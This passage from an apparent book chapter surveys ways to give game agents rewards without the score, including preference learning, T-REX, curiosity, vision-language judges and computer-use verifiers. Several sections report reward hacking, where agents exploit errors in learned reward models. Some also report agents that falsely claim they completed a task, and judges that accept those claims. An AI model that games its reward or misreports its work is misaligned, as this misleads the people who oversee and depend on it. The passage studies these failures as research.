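People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, viewing 275,000 agent steps, or about 0.6% of the 50 million in a training run. The labelling took roughly five hours per game. Christiano and colleagues estimate that it cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

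### Results in seven games

Christiano and colleagues compared these agents with others that trained on the engine reward. They also ran their method with synthetic labels, where a program picked the clip with the higher engine reward.

| Game | Result relative to training on the engine reward |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider, Pong | Synthetic labels matched it or came close, even with only 3,300 labels |
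| Seaquest | Synthetic labels came near it, but the agent learned more slowly |
| Q*bert | As in Seaquest, but with human labels the agent never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders | Synthetic labels never matched it, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Synthetic labels never matched it; the agent reached 20 points, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Human labels did better than the engine reward |

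On most games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. They often roughly matched the results from 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each game had only one run with human labels, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short Q*bert clips were hard to judge.

In Enduro, human judgment can improve on the score. An agent that presses buttons at random seldom passes another car, so it gets little engine reward to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

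The learned reward can also serve a goal that the score doesn't measure, for which even an accurate score reader would be no help. Christiano and colleagues made about 1,300 comparisons themselves and used them to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The agent did so for a substantial part of the game, although changes in the background confused it.

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the synthetic labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same rally went on and on. They explain that the agent encounters different situations as it learns, while the reward model has captured only part of the true reward. The early clips probably show many missed balls and few points won, so the model would learn much more about losing than winning.

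### What covering the score tests

If the score had stayed visible, good results wouldn't show whether the reward model had learned from exploding ships or from changing digits. Covering it makes the game more like a task with no scoreboard, such as cleaning a table. Covering the score may also be closer to how people play, since Keen Technologies remarks in its talk notes that players don't look at the rising score very much.

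Covering the score removes the most dependable evidence on the screen, which is reliable whichever agent is playing. A model that relies on explosions and bricks has to learn what each of them is worth and may misjudge an event it has rarely seen. Christiano and colleagues tested several changes to their method, but they didn't test leaving the score visible, so their results don't show how much the black rectangle reduced performance.

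It is also hard to say what should count as a score display. In Breakout, the gaps in the wall show how many bricks the player has destroyed, which is close to what the score shows, but covering the wall would remove the game.

### Learning from ranked recordings

Providing comparisons throughout training takes people hours. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that needed only twelve recordings per game, ranked from worst to best. It uses the frames but not the player's actions. The recordings came from partly trained PPO agents that played rather badly. The aim was to infer from the ranking what separates better play from worse, and then to train an agent to play better than in any of the recordings.

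Twelve recordings form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and the ranking says which of each pair is better. The program cuts 6,000 pairs of clips from these recordings, each clip 50 to 100 observations long, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked game as the better one. The loss is the same as before,

L = −ln [exp(R̂(better)) / (exp(R̂(better)) + exp(R̂(worse)))],

with R̂ again the sum of the model's outputs over a clip. Some labels are wrong, because a good game has poor moments, but most point in the right direction.

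The clip from the better game starts at the same point in its game as the other clip, or later. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random pairing. They think it avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one and favours rewards that rise as the player gets further.

This rule would make a visible score especially misleading. The preferred clip comes from the same point or later in a better game, so it usually shows a higher score. A model could fit most of the labels by outputting 3 for a three-digit score and 4 for a four-digit one. An agent that had reached 1,000 points would receive a reward of 4 on every step, even if it stood still. Brown and colleagues masked the score to prevent this kind of solution, and they give digit count as their example.

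They covered more of the screen than Christiano and colleagues had. In every game they covered the number of lives. They also covered the sector number and the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider, the diver count and oxygen meter in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero. In Enduro they covered the lower half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race.

Masks like these can also remove information that matters for good play. Without the oxygen meter, the reward model can't distinguish a submarine with plenty of air from one that is about to run out.

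They can also miss something that works much like a score. To see which parts of the picture affect the predicted reward, Brown and colleagues covered one patch of 3 by 3 pixels at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In Enduro, the prediction depended partly on the odometer, which rises as the car moves along the road and which they had left visible. They didn't repeat the experiment with the odometer covered, and the odometer may account for some of their success in Enduro.

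### What T-REX achieved

The table compares the best of the twelve recordings with an agent trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames. Each T-REX figure is the best average from three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
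| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. It scored zero in Hero, which involves finding a way through mazes, rescuing people and destroying enemies.

An agent can score highly even when its reward model is poor. Brown and colleagues tested their models on recordings of better play than any the models had trained on. For Q*bert, the predicted totals agreed poorly with the true scores, but the agent scored forty times as much as the best recording. It had found a repeatable way to make the enemy Coily jump off the edge of the pyramid, which none of the recordings showed. In Pong, by contrast, the model had learned to prefer long games without a clear winner, much like the Pong agent that Christiano and colleagues trained without fresh labels. In both cases, the reward model stayed fixed while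 the agent changed.

The rankings so far came from the engine's scores. Brown and colleagues also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare the recordings. They collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. These labels agreed with the true scores for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. Enduro had the least accurate labels, and the agent's average score there fell from 587 to 0.03.

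When T-REX learned from recordings of human beginners instead of PPO agents, it beat the best human in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored only 551 points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with the human's 1,360, and none in Montezuma's Revenge. Both games require a player to navigate a maze while balancing several goals.

### Following a video from YouTube

If a recording shows someone playing well, an agent can earn reward for reaching the same situations in the same order. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary videos of Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye as the recordings. These games rarely give points, so an agent that explores at random finds almost nothing to learn from.

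A program can't just compare the videos' pixels with the emulator's, because the videos differ in size, colour and proportions, and some have text or other images on top. So Aytar and colleagues trained a network to turn four consecutive frames into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Two embeddings should be similar whenever their frames show the same situation.

The network learned this from two prediction tasks, using three videos per game and no labels. In the first, it received two frames from one video and predicted how far apart they were, choosing among six ranges from "the same frame" to "21 to 200 frames". To do this well, it has to represent things that change as the game goes on. In the second, it received a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack and predicted how far apart in time they were. Atari games make sounds when the player jumps, picks something up or scores,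 so this task encourages the network to represent the objects involved in those events. Aytar and colleagues don't mention masking the score, but the network was never given the meaning of the digits.

The embedding was tested by matching a frame from one video to the most similar frame in a second video, then matching that frame back to the most similar one in the first video. A match is consistent if it ends within one frame of the starting frame. Matches were consistent for 44% of frames with the trained embedding and 31% with plain pixels.

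To produce the reward, the program places a checkpoint at every 16th frame of a single video, which is about one per second. It shifts the embeddings so that their average is zero, scales each to length 1, and compares the agent's current embedding u with a checkpoint's embedding v:

r = 0.5 if u · v > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If each embedding had only two numbers, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6) would have a dot product of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the agent would get the reward. If v were (0.8, −0.6), the dot product would be 0 and the agent would get no reward. Only the next two checkpoints can give a reward, which stops the agent from collecting the same one over and over. The agent also receives its distance from these two checkpoints as an extra input.

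The table gives the average score of the best policy over 200 games.

| Game | Average human | Video reward only | Video and engine reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

With the engine reward alone, the same learning algorithm scored nothing in the first two games and found only the first two rewards in Private Eye. With checkpoints based on pixels, it reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye and made no progress in the other two. So most of the improvement came from the trained embedding. The agent beat an average human in all three games without needing the score.

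However, the method needs a good player to follow. Brown and colleagues point out that it rewards the agent for imitating a recording, not for surpassing it. The four Private Eye videos ended with 101,500 to 101,800 points, slightly more than the agent scored. T-REX can learn from much worse play, but it failed at Montezuma's Revenge, where a single good video was enough for Aytar and colleagues' method.

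### Measuring progress by comparing images

A much simpler kind of matching is enough if the program only has to recognise a few fixed screens. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how far vision-language models get in ten games from the 1990s. The models receive only the game's picture as they play, with no reward.

Zhang and colleagues took images of checkpoints, such as the end of a level, from YouTube walkthroughs that list when each level starts. A program computes a perceptual hash of each image, a short string of bits that stays nearly the same when the picture changes only slightly. While a model plays, the program hashes every frame and counts the bits that differ from each checkpoint's hash, a number called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two places, so their distance is 2. If the distance is below a threshold,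 the program treats the checkpoint as reached. People who compete to finish games quickly use similar software to time their levels.

A model's score for a game is the time in the walkthrough of the furthest checkpoint it reached, divided by the walkthrough's length. For Kirby's Dream Land, the walkthrough lasts about 19 minutes and the first checkpoint is worth 4.8%, so it comes after about 55 seconds of skilled play. A model that gets lost just before that point scores 0%, the same as one that never leaves the title screen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't measure progress continuously. The early-2025 models they tested rarely reached even a first checkpoint, so the researchers had to work out finer scores by hand.

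They use these checkpoints to evaluate models, not to train them. As a training reward, the checkpoints would be very sparse. Aytar and colleagues placed a checkpoint about every second of play and needed a trained embedding to recognise them, since most moments in a game don't look exactly the same twice. A screen that marks the end of a level usually looks exactly the same each time, so a hash can recognise it.

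### Finding a score that nobody has pointed out

All of these methods need somebody to rank, compare or choose recordings. Tom Murphy's program learnfun (2013) instead looks for values that keep rising while a person plays a Nintendo Entertainment System game, on the assumption that people mostly make progress. It records the console's 2,048 bytes of working memory during play and searches for bytes whose values go up over time.

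A score or a position often spreads over several bytes, so Learnfun looks for lexicographic orderings, which work like alphabetical order. It compares two moments by the first byte on a list, and moves on to the second byte only if the first is the same at both. The table continues the shooting game example from the first chapter. The game stores the upper two digits of its score in byte H and the lower two in byte L, and byte E holds an enemy's position.

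| Moment | H | L | E | Score on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 133 | 90 | 285 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 40 | 315 |
| 3 | 3 | 53 | 75 | 335 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 60 | 405 |

Byte L fails the test on its own because it falls twice. Byte H never falls, but it stays the same when the player earns 20 points between moments 2 and 3. The list (H, L) rises at every step, from (2, 133) to (3, 21), then (3, 53) and (4, 5). The list (L, H) fails at the first step, where L drops from 133 to 21. No list that starts with E works either. The program has found the score without being told that the bytes hold digits or how the game encodes them. It can detect that the score rose but not that the player earned 30 points, and a clipped reward requires only the rise.

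The search also finds values that aren't scores. A frame counter passes the test perfectly, although it rises whatever the player does. The player's position and the level number may pass too, and these can be more useful than the score. Learnfun keeps many orderings, and a companion program, playfun, looks for button presses that make them rise.

Learnfun reads memory, so it doesn't solve the problem of an agent that has only the screen. Its search relies on a byte holding 4 being larger than a byte holding 3, and the pixels of printed digits have no such order. A screen-based version would first have to find the digit positions and sort the shapes into ten groups, then learn the order of the groups, perhaps from how they follow one another as the score rises.

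### Curiosity without a reward

Some agents learn without a reward for playing well. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games and six other environments with curiosity as the only reward. Curiosity here means the error in the agent's own predictions. One network φ turns each frame into a list of features, and another network f predicts the features of the next frame from the current frame and the action:

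rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

If f predicts the features (1, 2) and the next frame has (1, 4), the reward is 0² + 2² = 4. Once f has been trained on this event many times and predicts (1, 3.9), the reward is only 0.01. The agent therefore earns more by reaching situations that f can't yet predict.

Like Christiano and colleagues, Burda and colleagues withheld the end-of-game signal. They note that with this signal, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout, so an agent that appeared to learn from curiosity could really be learning to survive.

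The choice of features had a large effect. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every game where Burda and colleagues compared the methods. Agents using features from an untrained network with random weights beat random play in 70% of the Atari games. Agents using inverse dynamics features, which come from a network that learns to guess the agent's action from the frames before and after it, did so in 75%. Beating random play is a weak test, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the engine reward.

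Breakout is one game where curiosity and score go together. Each hit removes a brick and earns points, and the more bricks the ball hits in a row, the more complicated and less predictable the remaining pattern becomes. When the agent runs out of lives, the full wall returns. The agent has seen that wall many times and can predict it well, so losing brings little curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers often reward progress with something new. But they also name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games where exploration may not lead to points, and a curious agent can even do worse than random play.

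Curiosity also fails when something stays unpredictable forever. Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Each new picture produced a prediction error, however often the agent had changed the channel. Agents that also received a reward for finding the goal learned far more slowly with the television than without it, although some still learned to reach the goal after long training. Burda and colleagues didn't see this problem in the games.

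In his 2025 talk, Carmack suggested that curiosity might lead an agent to learn to read the score digits on the screen. The notes from Keen Technologies mention the idea in one sentence and report no test of it. The study by Burda and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because the researchers measured how many points the agents earned, not whether the networks could tell the digits apart. Researchers could test the idea directly by training one curious agent with the score visible and another with it covered, then using probes like those of Anand and colleagues to check whether the first agent's features contain the score.

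Either result is plausible. The score's digits change at moments that are hard to predict, so they cause prediction errors until the network learns which events earn points and how one number follows another. But these errors are a small part of the total, as in the frame-predicting network that Anand and colleagues probed. Inverse dynamics features may leave out the digits, since a change in the score seldom shows which way the player just moved the joystick.

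An agent that learned to predict the digits perfectly still wouldn't have a reward for scoring. Its curiosity reward from the digits would shrink as its predictions improved, and it would have received just as much from a score that counted down. It would need another signal to learn that a higher number is better.

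## Asking a vision-language model what the screen shows

A vision-language model's training text includes many statements that a higher score is better, as well as descriptions of exploding ships, open doors and completed purchases. A designer can therefore state a goal in words, give the model images of the screen and turn its output into a reward.

### Three early methods

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns a text into an embedding g and the other turns an image into an embedding s. Training makes the two similar when the text describes the image. The reward is the cosine similarity between a sentence that describes the goal and the current picture:

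R = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

Aytar and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between frames and checkpoints, but here one of the two embeddings comes from a sentence.

Much of a picture's embedding has nothing to do with the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a sentence for the neutral scene, such as "a humanoid robot" beside the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

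R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through the embeddings of the two sentences. At α = 0 this is the cosine similarity again, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g). A larger α discards more of the features that don't distinguish a kneeling robot from any other robot.

A simulated humanoid given one-sentence goals learned to kneel, do the splits and hold three other poses in 100% of test runs. It put its hands on its hips in 64%, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. One of the researchers judged the runs.

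In MountainCar, a car has to climb a hill. Agents failed to learn this from CLIP's reward when the game had its usual plain graphics, but after Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures, agents succeeded every time with most values of α. The researchers suspect that plain drawings are too unlike the pictures in CLIP's training data. Atari graphics are hardly more realistic, so CLIP's reward may fail there too. Similarity can also be too coarse a measure of progress. *Preference VLM* (2025) measured similarity over a recording of an expert doing a robot task and found that it only partly followed the expert's progress.

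Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned similarity into a yes-or-no judgment. They compared the picture with the goal and with other goals from a list, and computed the probability

p = exp(s · g / τ) / Σ exp(s · g′ / τ)

The sum runs over every goal g′ on the list, including g, and a smaller τ makes small differences in similarity matter more. If p is above a threshold β, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it gets 0. The reward therefore depends on which other goals the designer lists. Suppose τ is 0.05, β is 0.5, and the picture's similarities to three goals are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The first goal gets a probability of 0.67, so the agent gets a reward of 1. If the designer replaced the second goal with one whose similarity was also 0.30, the first goal's probability would fall to 0.47 and the agent would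 get 0 for the same picture.

Baumli and colleagues tested this reward in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, where the task was to open a named app. Larger models gave more accurate rewards, and agents trained on those rewards did better. The prompt "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", perhaps because captions describe pictures and rarely give commands.

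*RL-VLM-F* (2024) instead gives the model two images and the goal in words. The model first describes and compares the images, and a second query turns this text into a preference. A smaller reward model then trains on many such preferences, much as Christiano and colleagues' reward model trained on contractors' choices. The vision-language model only has to label a sample of pairs, while the reward model computes the reward at every step. A single image can't show movement, so a follow-up, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), compares the first, middle and last frames of two clips.

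*Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) uses the developers' manuals for Atari games, without asking a model to judge the screen. One module extracts useful information from a manual, and a second uses it to assign extra rewards to events detected in the game. An ordinary learning algorithm receives these rewards. For example, if a manual warns against touching ghosts, a collision could bring an immediate penalty. The manual shows which events are good or bad, but the program still has to detect them.

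### SIMA 2 and its scorer

More recent systems often give a general model the instruction and a record of the whole attempt, then ask it to judge the attempt. One example in games is Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025). The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models in Google's Gemini family. It receives video frames and an instruction such as "Gather the berries", and outputs text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

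The agent first learned from recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. A new game comes without such checks, so the team built a training loop out of three models:

1. A Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A separate Gemini model receives the video of the attempt and the text of the task, and gives a score from 0 to 100.
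4. The attempt and its score go into a dataset, which the team uses to train the next version of the agent.

The scorer has no access to the game's internal state. It follows a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted this rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired attempts. By convention, a score of 50 or more counts as success, but a score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the agent succeeded.

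SIMA Team tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had not previously been trained on. The original agent reached 50 points on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. However, the scorer that measured this improvement also supplied the training signal, so an agent that had only learned to produce videos the scorer rates highly would show the same improvement.

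A separate test provides better evidence because its result doesn't depend on a video's score. The team let the agent practise on tasks that Gemini proposed, then gave it instructions by hand to see how far it could get through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour, which the game allows only if the player has the materials.

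The loop also worked in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes as the agent moves through them. Genie 3 has no conventional game engine with a list of objects or a score that a programmer could use as a reward. After practice in city scenes, the agent scored higher on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised.

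These models appear to be better at judging an attempt than making one. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks across ten environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, but a Gemini model's scores were still good enough to improve an agent. SIMA Team don't report the scorer's precision or recall in the main text, so it is unclear how many scores can be wrong before the agent stops improving.

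### Judges for computer use

Researchers have measured such errors more thoroughly for agents that use websites and desktop programs. A program can sometimes check the outcome directly, for example by looking for a file the agent should have created. Like reading a score from memory, this has the drawback that somebody has to write a check for every task. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) gives this drawback as its reason for using a model as the judge when training agents on varied tasks.

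A judge's precision is the share of the attempts it accepts that succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful attempts that it accepts. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured both for twelve model judges, using expert labels on 1,302 attempts by four web agents. The table shows three judges that received the final screenshot, one that received a text description of the final page, and the official rule-based checks.

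| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o, page description | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No model judge reached a precision of 70%. The rules produced fewer false positives but rejected many good answers. One rule required the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

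When the judges made mistakes, they had often relied on the agent's own account of its work. In one task, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this.

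*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 agent attempts on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each attempt, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges normally received the last five screenshots along with the agent's actions and reasoning. The paper also includes a hard set of 284 attempts, mostly ones on which the human labellers had disagreed.

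| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Failures rejected, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

About 43% of the attempts in the full set succeeded, so these rates give a precision of 86% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is close to what Lù and colleagues found. The best judges have therefore improved a good deal, but most of the others still err toward accepting failures. Across all the judges, Sun and colleagues counted three wrongly accepted failures for every wrongly rejected success.

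Their experiments also help explain why. Changing which screenshots a judge received, or how many, had little effect on overall accuracy. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Lù and colleagues had found a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini, whose precision fell only from 64.5% with the final screenshot to 60.7% without any view of the page. *CUARewardBench* (2025) describes current reward models as relying only on visual input, but its own definition of an attempt includes the agent's written reasoning. Such a judge may depend on screenshots much less than that description suggests.

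An Atari agent such as DQN doesn't write an account of its play. It couldn't mislead a judge with false claims, but the judge would lose the evidence that these judges use most, so we can infer little from their accuracy about how well they would do from game frames alone.

### Making judges stricter

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tried to reduce false successes by changing the procedure around the model. Their Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and gives them priority over the agent's claims. A final pass looks for actions the user didn't request, such as adding a warranty to a purchase.

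On 140 web attempts, the verifier accepted 1% of failures as successes, compared with 45% for the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark and 22% for the newer WebJudge. On another 106 attempts, the figures were 8%, 60% and 40%. However, the verifier also rejected about three in ten real successes on both sets. When the WebVoyager judge used the same underlying model as the verifier, its false acceptances on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. The stronger model therefore explains much of the drop in false acceptances, while the verifier's procedure helps it accept more of the real successes.

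Some judges produce a score, so the designer can make them stricter by raising the threshold for success. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained one with 9 billion parameters and varied its threshold on the attempts from AgentRewardBench. The area under the resulting ROC curve was 0.935. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. The area doesn't depend on how common success is, but the precision at any threshold does.

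### When success is rare

Benchmarks usually contain a fair mix of successes and failures, but an agent that is just starting to learn may succeed only once in a hundred attempts. In 10,000 such attempts, Claude Opus 4.8, with the error rates that Sun and colleagues measured, would accept 91 of the 100 successes. It would also accept 11.1% of the 9,900 failures, or 1,099 attempts. Only 91 of the 1,190 accepted attempts, or 7.6%, would be real successes.

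The table repeats this calculation for other judges. The last column shows what their precision would be if half of all attempts succeeded.

| Judge and source of its error rates | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Precision at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Sun and colleagues | 97 | 3,069 | 3.1% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sun and colleagues | 91 | 1,099 | 7.7% | 89% |
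| Universal Verifier, 106 attempts | 69 | 792 | 8.0% | 90% |
| Universal Verifier, 140 attempts | 68 | 99 | 41% | 99% |

At a 1% success rate, the reliability of a judge's acceptances depends almost entirely on how often it accepts a failure. The verifier does better because it accepts 1% of failures instead of 8%, although it misses about a third of the successes. That 1% is uncertain because the published rates imply that the set contained only about 60 failures, so one more false acceptance would more than double it. These rates may also differ for a beginner, whose failures may be more obvious than those in a benchmark.

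The effect on training depends on how the algorithm uses the verdicts. If it trains the agent to imitate accepted attempts, 92% of the examples from Claude Opus 4.8 would be failures. If it uses the verdicts as rewards, a success receives 0.91 on average and a failure 0.11, so the rewards still favor success. This holds as long as the errors are random, but Sun and colleagues found that strong judges tend to make mistakes on the same attempts. A majority vote of the best three was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone. An agent could therefore find a kind of failure that the judge regularly accepts, which the next chapter discusses.

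Costs are rare too, at least with a competent agent. Lù and colleagues also asked their judges whether an agent had done something unnecessary that could have unintended side effects. Given only the final screenshot, GPT-4o mini found 31.9% of these cases, and just 6.6% of its warnings were correct. If every warning gave the agent a cost, most of those costs would be for harmless behaviour, and about two thirds of the side effects would receive none.

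### Reading a number or judging a task

Carmack remarked that a multimodal model can read a score off a screenshot. That is simpler than judging whether an agent completed a task, as these models do. A score has one correct reading, and for an Atari game a programmer can check it against the game's memory. Whether a task was completed depends on what the person wanted and on events that the last screenshot may not show.

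Even careful people disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that the experts behind AgentRewardBench had labelled successful, and judged eight of them failures under their own guidelines. In another of their tests, annotators who saw the verifier's reasons changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Sun and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or check it on the computer. A judge's measured accuracy is therefore its agreement with one set of rules for success, whereas a score reader's error rate doesn't depend on such rules.

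SIMA Team use both text recognition and human judgment to evaluate their agent in commercial games. They wrote programs that recognise text on the screen, such as a message that appears when the player picks something up. For many tasks the text has to stay visible for several seconds, so that an agent doesn't get credit for passing through the right menu by accident. These programs take little compute to run, but they cover only outcomes that the game displays as recognisable text. For other tasks the team paid people to judge videos and collected five ratings per video.

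No published test seems to compare a general model with a small score reader on the same Atari frames, so a comparison has to combine separate measurements. The small network for QWOP read 97% of its test images correctly. The best judge in *OSReward* judged 89.7% of attempts correctly, but its task was harder and each verdict covered a whole attempt. Repeatability is easier to compare. A template matcher always gives the same answer for the same image, whereas Sun and colleagues found that 6% to 9% of verdicts changed when they reran a judge on the same input with some randomness in its output. A designer can reduce that randomness, but this doesn't make the answer correct.

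The difference in price is much clearer. Judging all 1,019 attempts once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or roughly 10 and 4 cents per attempt. If the five screenshots accounted for the whole price of an Opus judgment, each image would cost about 2 cents. At that rate, an agent that needs 15 rewards a second would cost over $1,000 an hour. This is a rough upper estimate, because a question about one small frame needs far less text than a judgment of a long attempt. A template matcher runs on the computer that already runs the agent, so its cost per frame is close to zero.

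These sources give no response times for the judges, but SIMA Team chose the smaller Flash-Lite model for their agent because larger ones respond too slowly for real-time play. A slow reward matters less than a slow action, since an agent like DQN stores its experience and learns from it later. Rocamonde and colleagues computed CLIP's rewards in batches from stored pictures. The judge still has to keep up on average, or the queue of unscored frames will keep growing while the agent plays.

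A designer can avoid most of this expense by calling the large model rarely. One verdict on an attempt of 100 steps costs a tenth of a cent per step at the higher price above, although the agent then has to work out which steps mattered. The designer can also train a smaller model on the large model's verdicts. Sun and colleagues did this with about 100,000 judgments on which several strong judges agreed. Their 35-billion-parameter model was 85.6% accurate and cost a thirtieth to a sixtieth as much as the most reliable judges.

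For a game that prints its score, a vision-language model may be most useful when a digit reader is least reliable. If an explosion covers the score, for example, the model can report that no score is visible, and the program can mark the reward as unobserved. The program could call the model only for images that a template matcher matches with low confidence.

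## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned reward

A reward model that is accurate on recorded frames can still train a bad policy. During training, the model scores frames from a policy that keeps changing, and each change makes actions with a high predicted reward more common. Some of these actions also earn engine reward, but the policy shifts just as readily towards actions whose reward the model overestimates. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

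### Picking the highest of many estimates

Suppose a game has one familiar way of playing that earns 5 points a minute, and a reward model trained on recordings of it correctly predicts 5. There are also many strange ways of playing that earn nothing. The recordings contain none of them, so the model's predictions for them scatter around the true value of 0, with a standard deviation of 2. An agent tries some of the strange ways, then adopts whichever way of playing has the highest prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the averages are:

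| Strange ways tried | Highest prediction among them | Agent's likely choice | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | Familiar | 5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | Either | 5 or 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | Strange | 0 |

In every row, the model makes no errors on its recordings, and its errors elsewhere average zero. The agent still does worse the more it searches, because the highest of many predictions is usually a large overestimate. Real training adjusts a policy gradually instead of working through a list, but it favours overestimates in a similar way.

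The agent can't cause random misreadings of a score, so they are less dangerous than a reward model's errors. A reward model gives the same wrong number whenever it sees the same frames, and an agent that finds those frames can go back to them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in language models, with a fixed reward model standing in for human judgment. As training against a learned reward model moved a policy away from its starting point, the policy's score from the fixed model first rose and then fell. The height of the peak depended smoothly on the size of the learned reward model, which made it predictable.

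The amount of preference data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a choice among random draws of varying quality, guided by M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the average improvement is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in true quality, p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old policy's. Once K passes the logarithm, the bound stops rising, and further training only risks over-optimization. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 24%. A formula of this form closely fitted the experimental results, but the experiments used written answers, and game frames may behave differently.

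### Demonstrations and preferences in nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method of Christiano and colleagues and examined where the learned reward went wrong. The agent first imitated an expert game tester, who had recorded themselves playing each game three to nine times. It used a variant of DQN with an extra loss that pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above those of the other actions.

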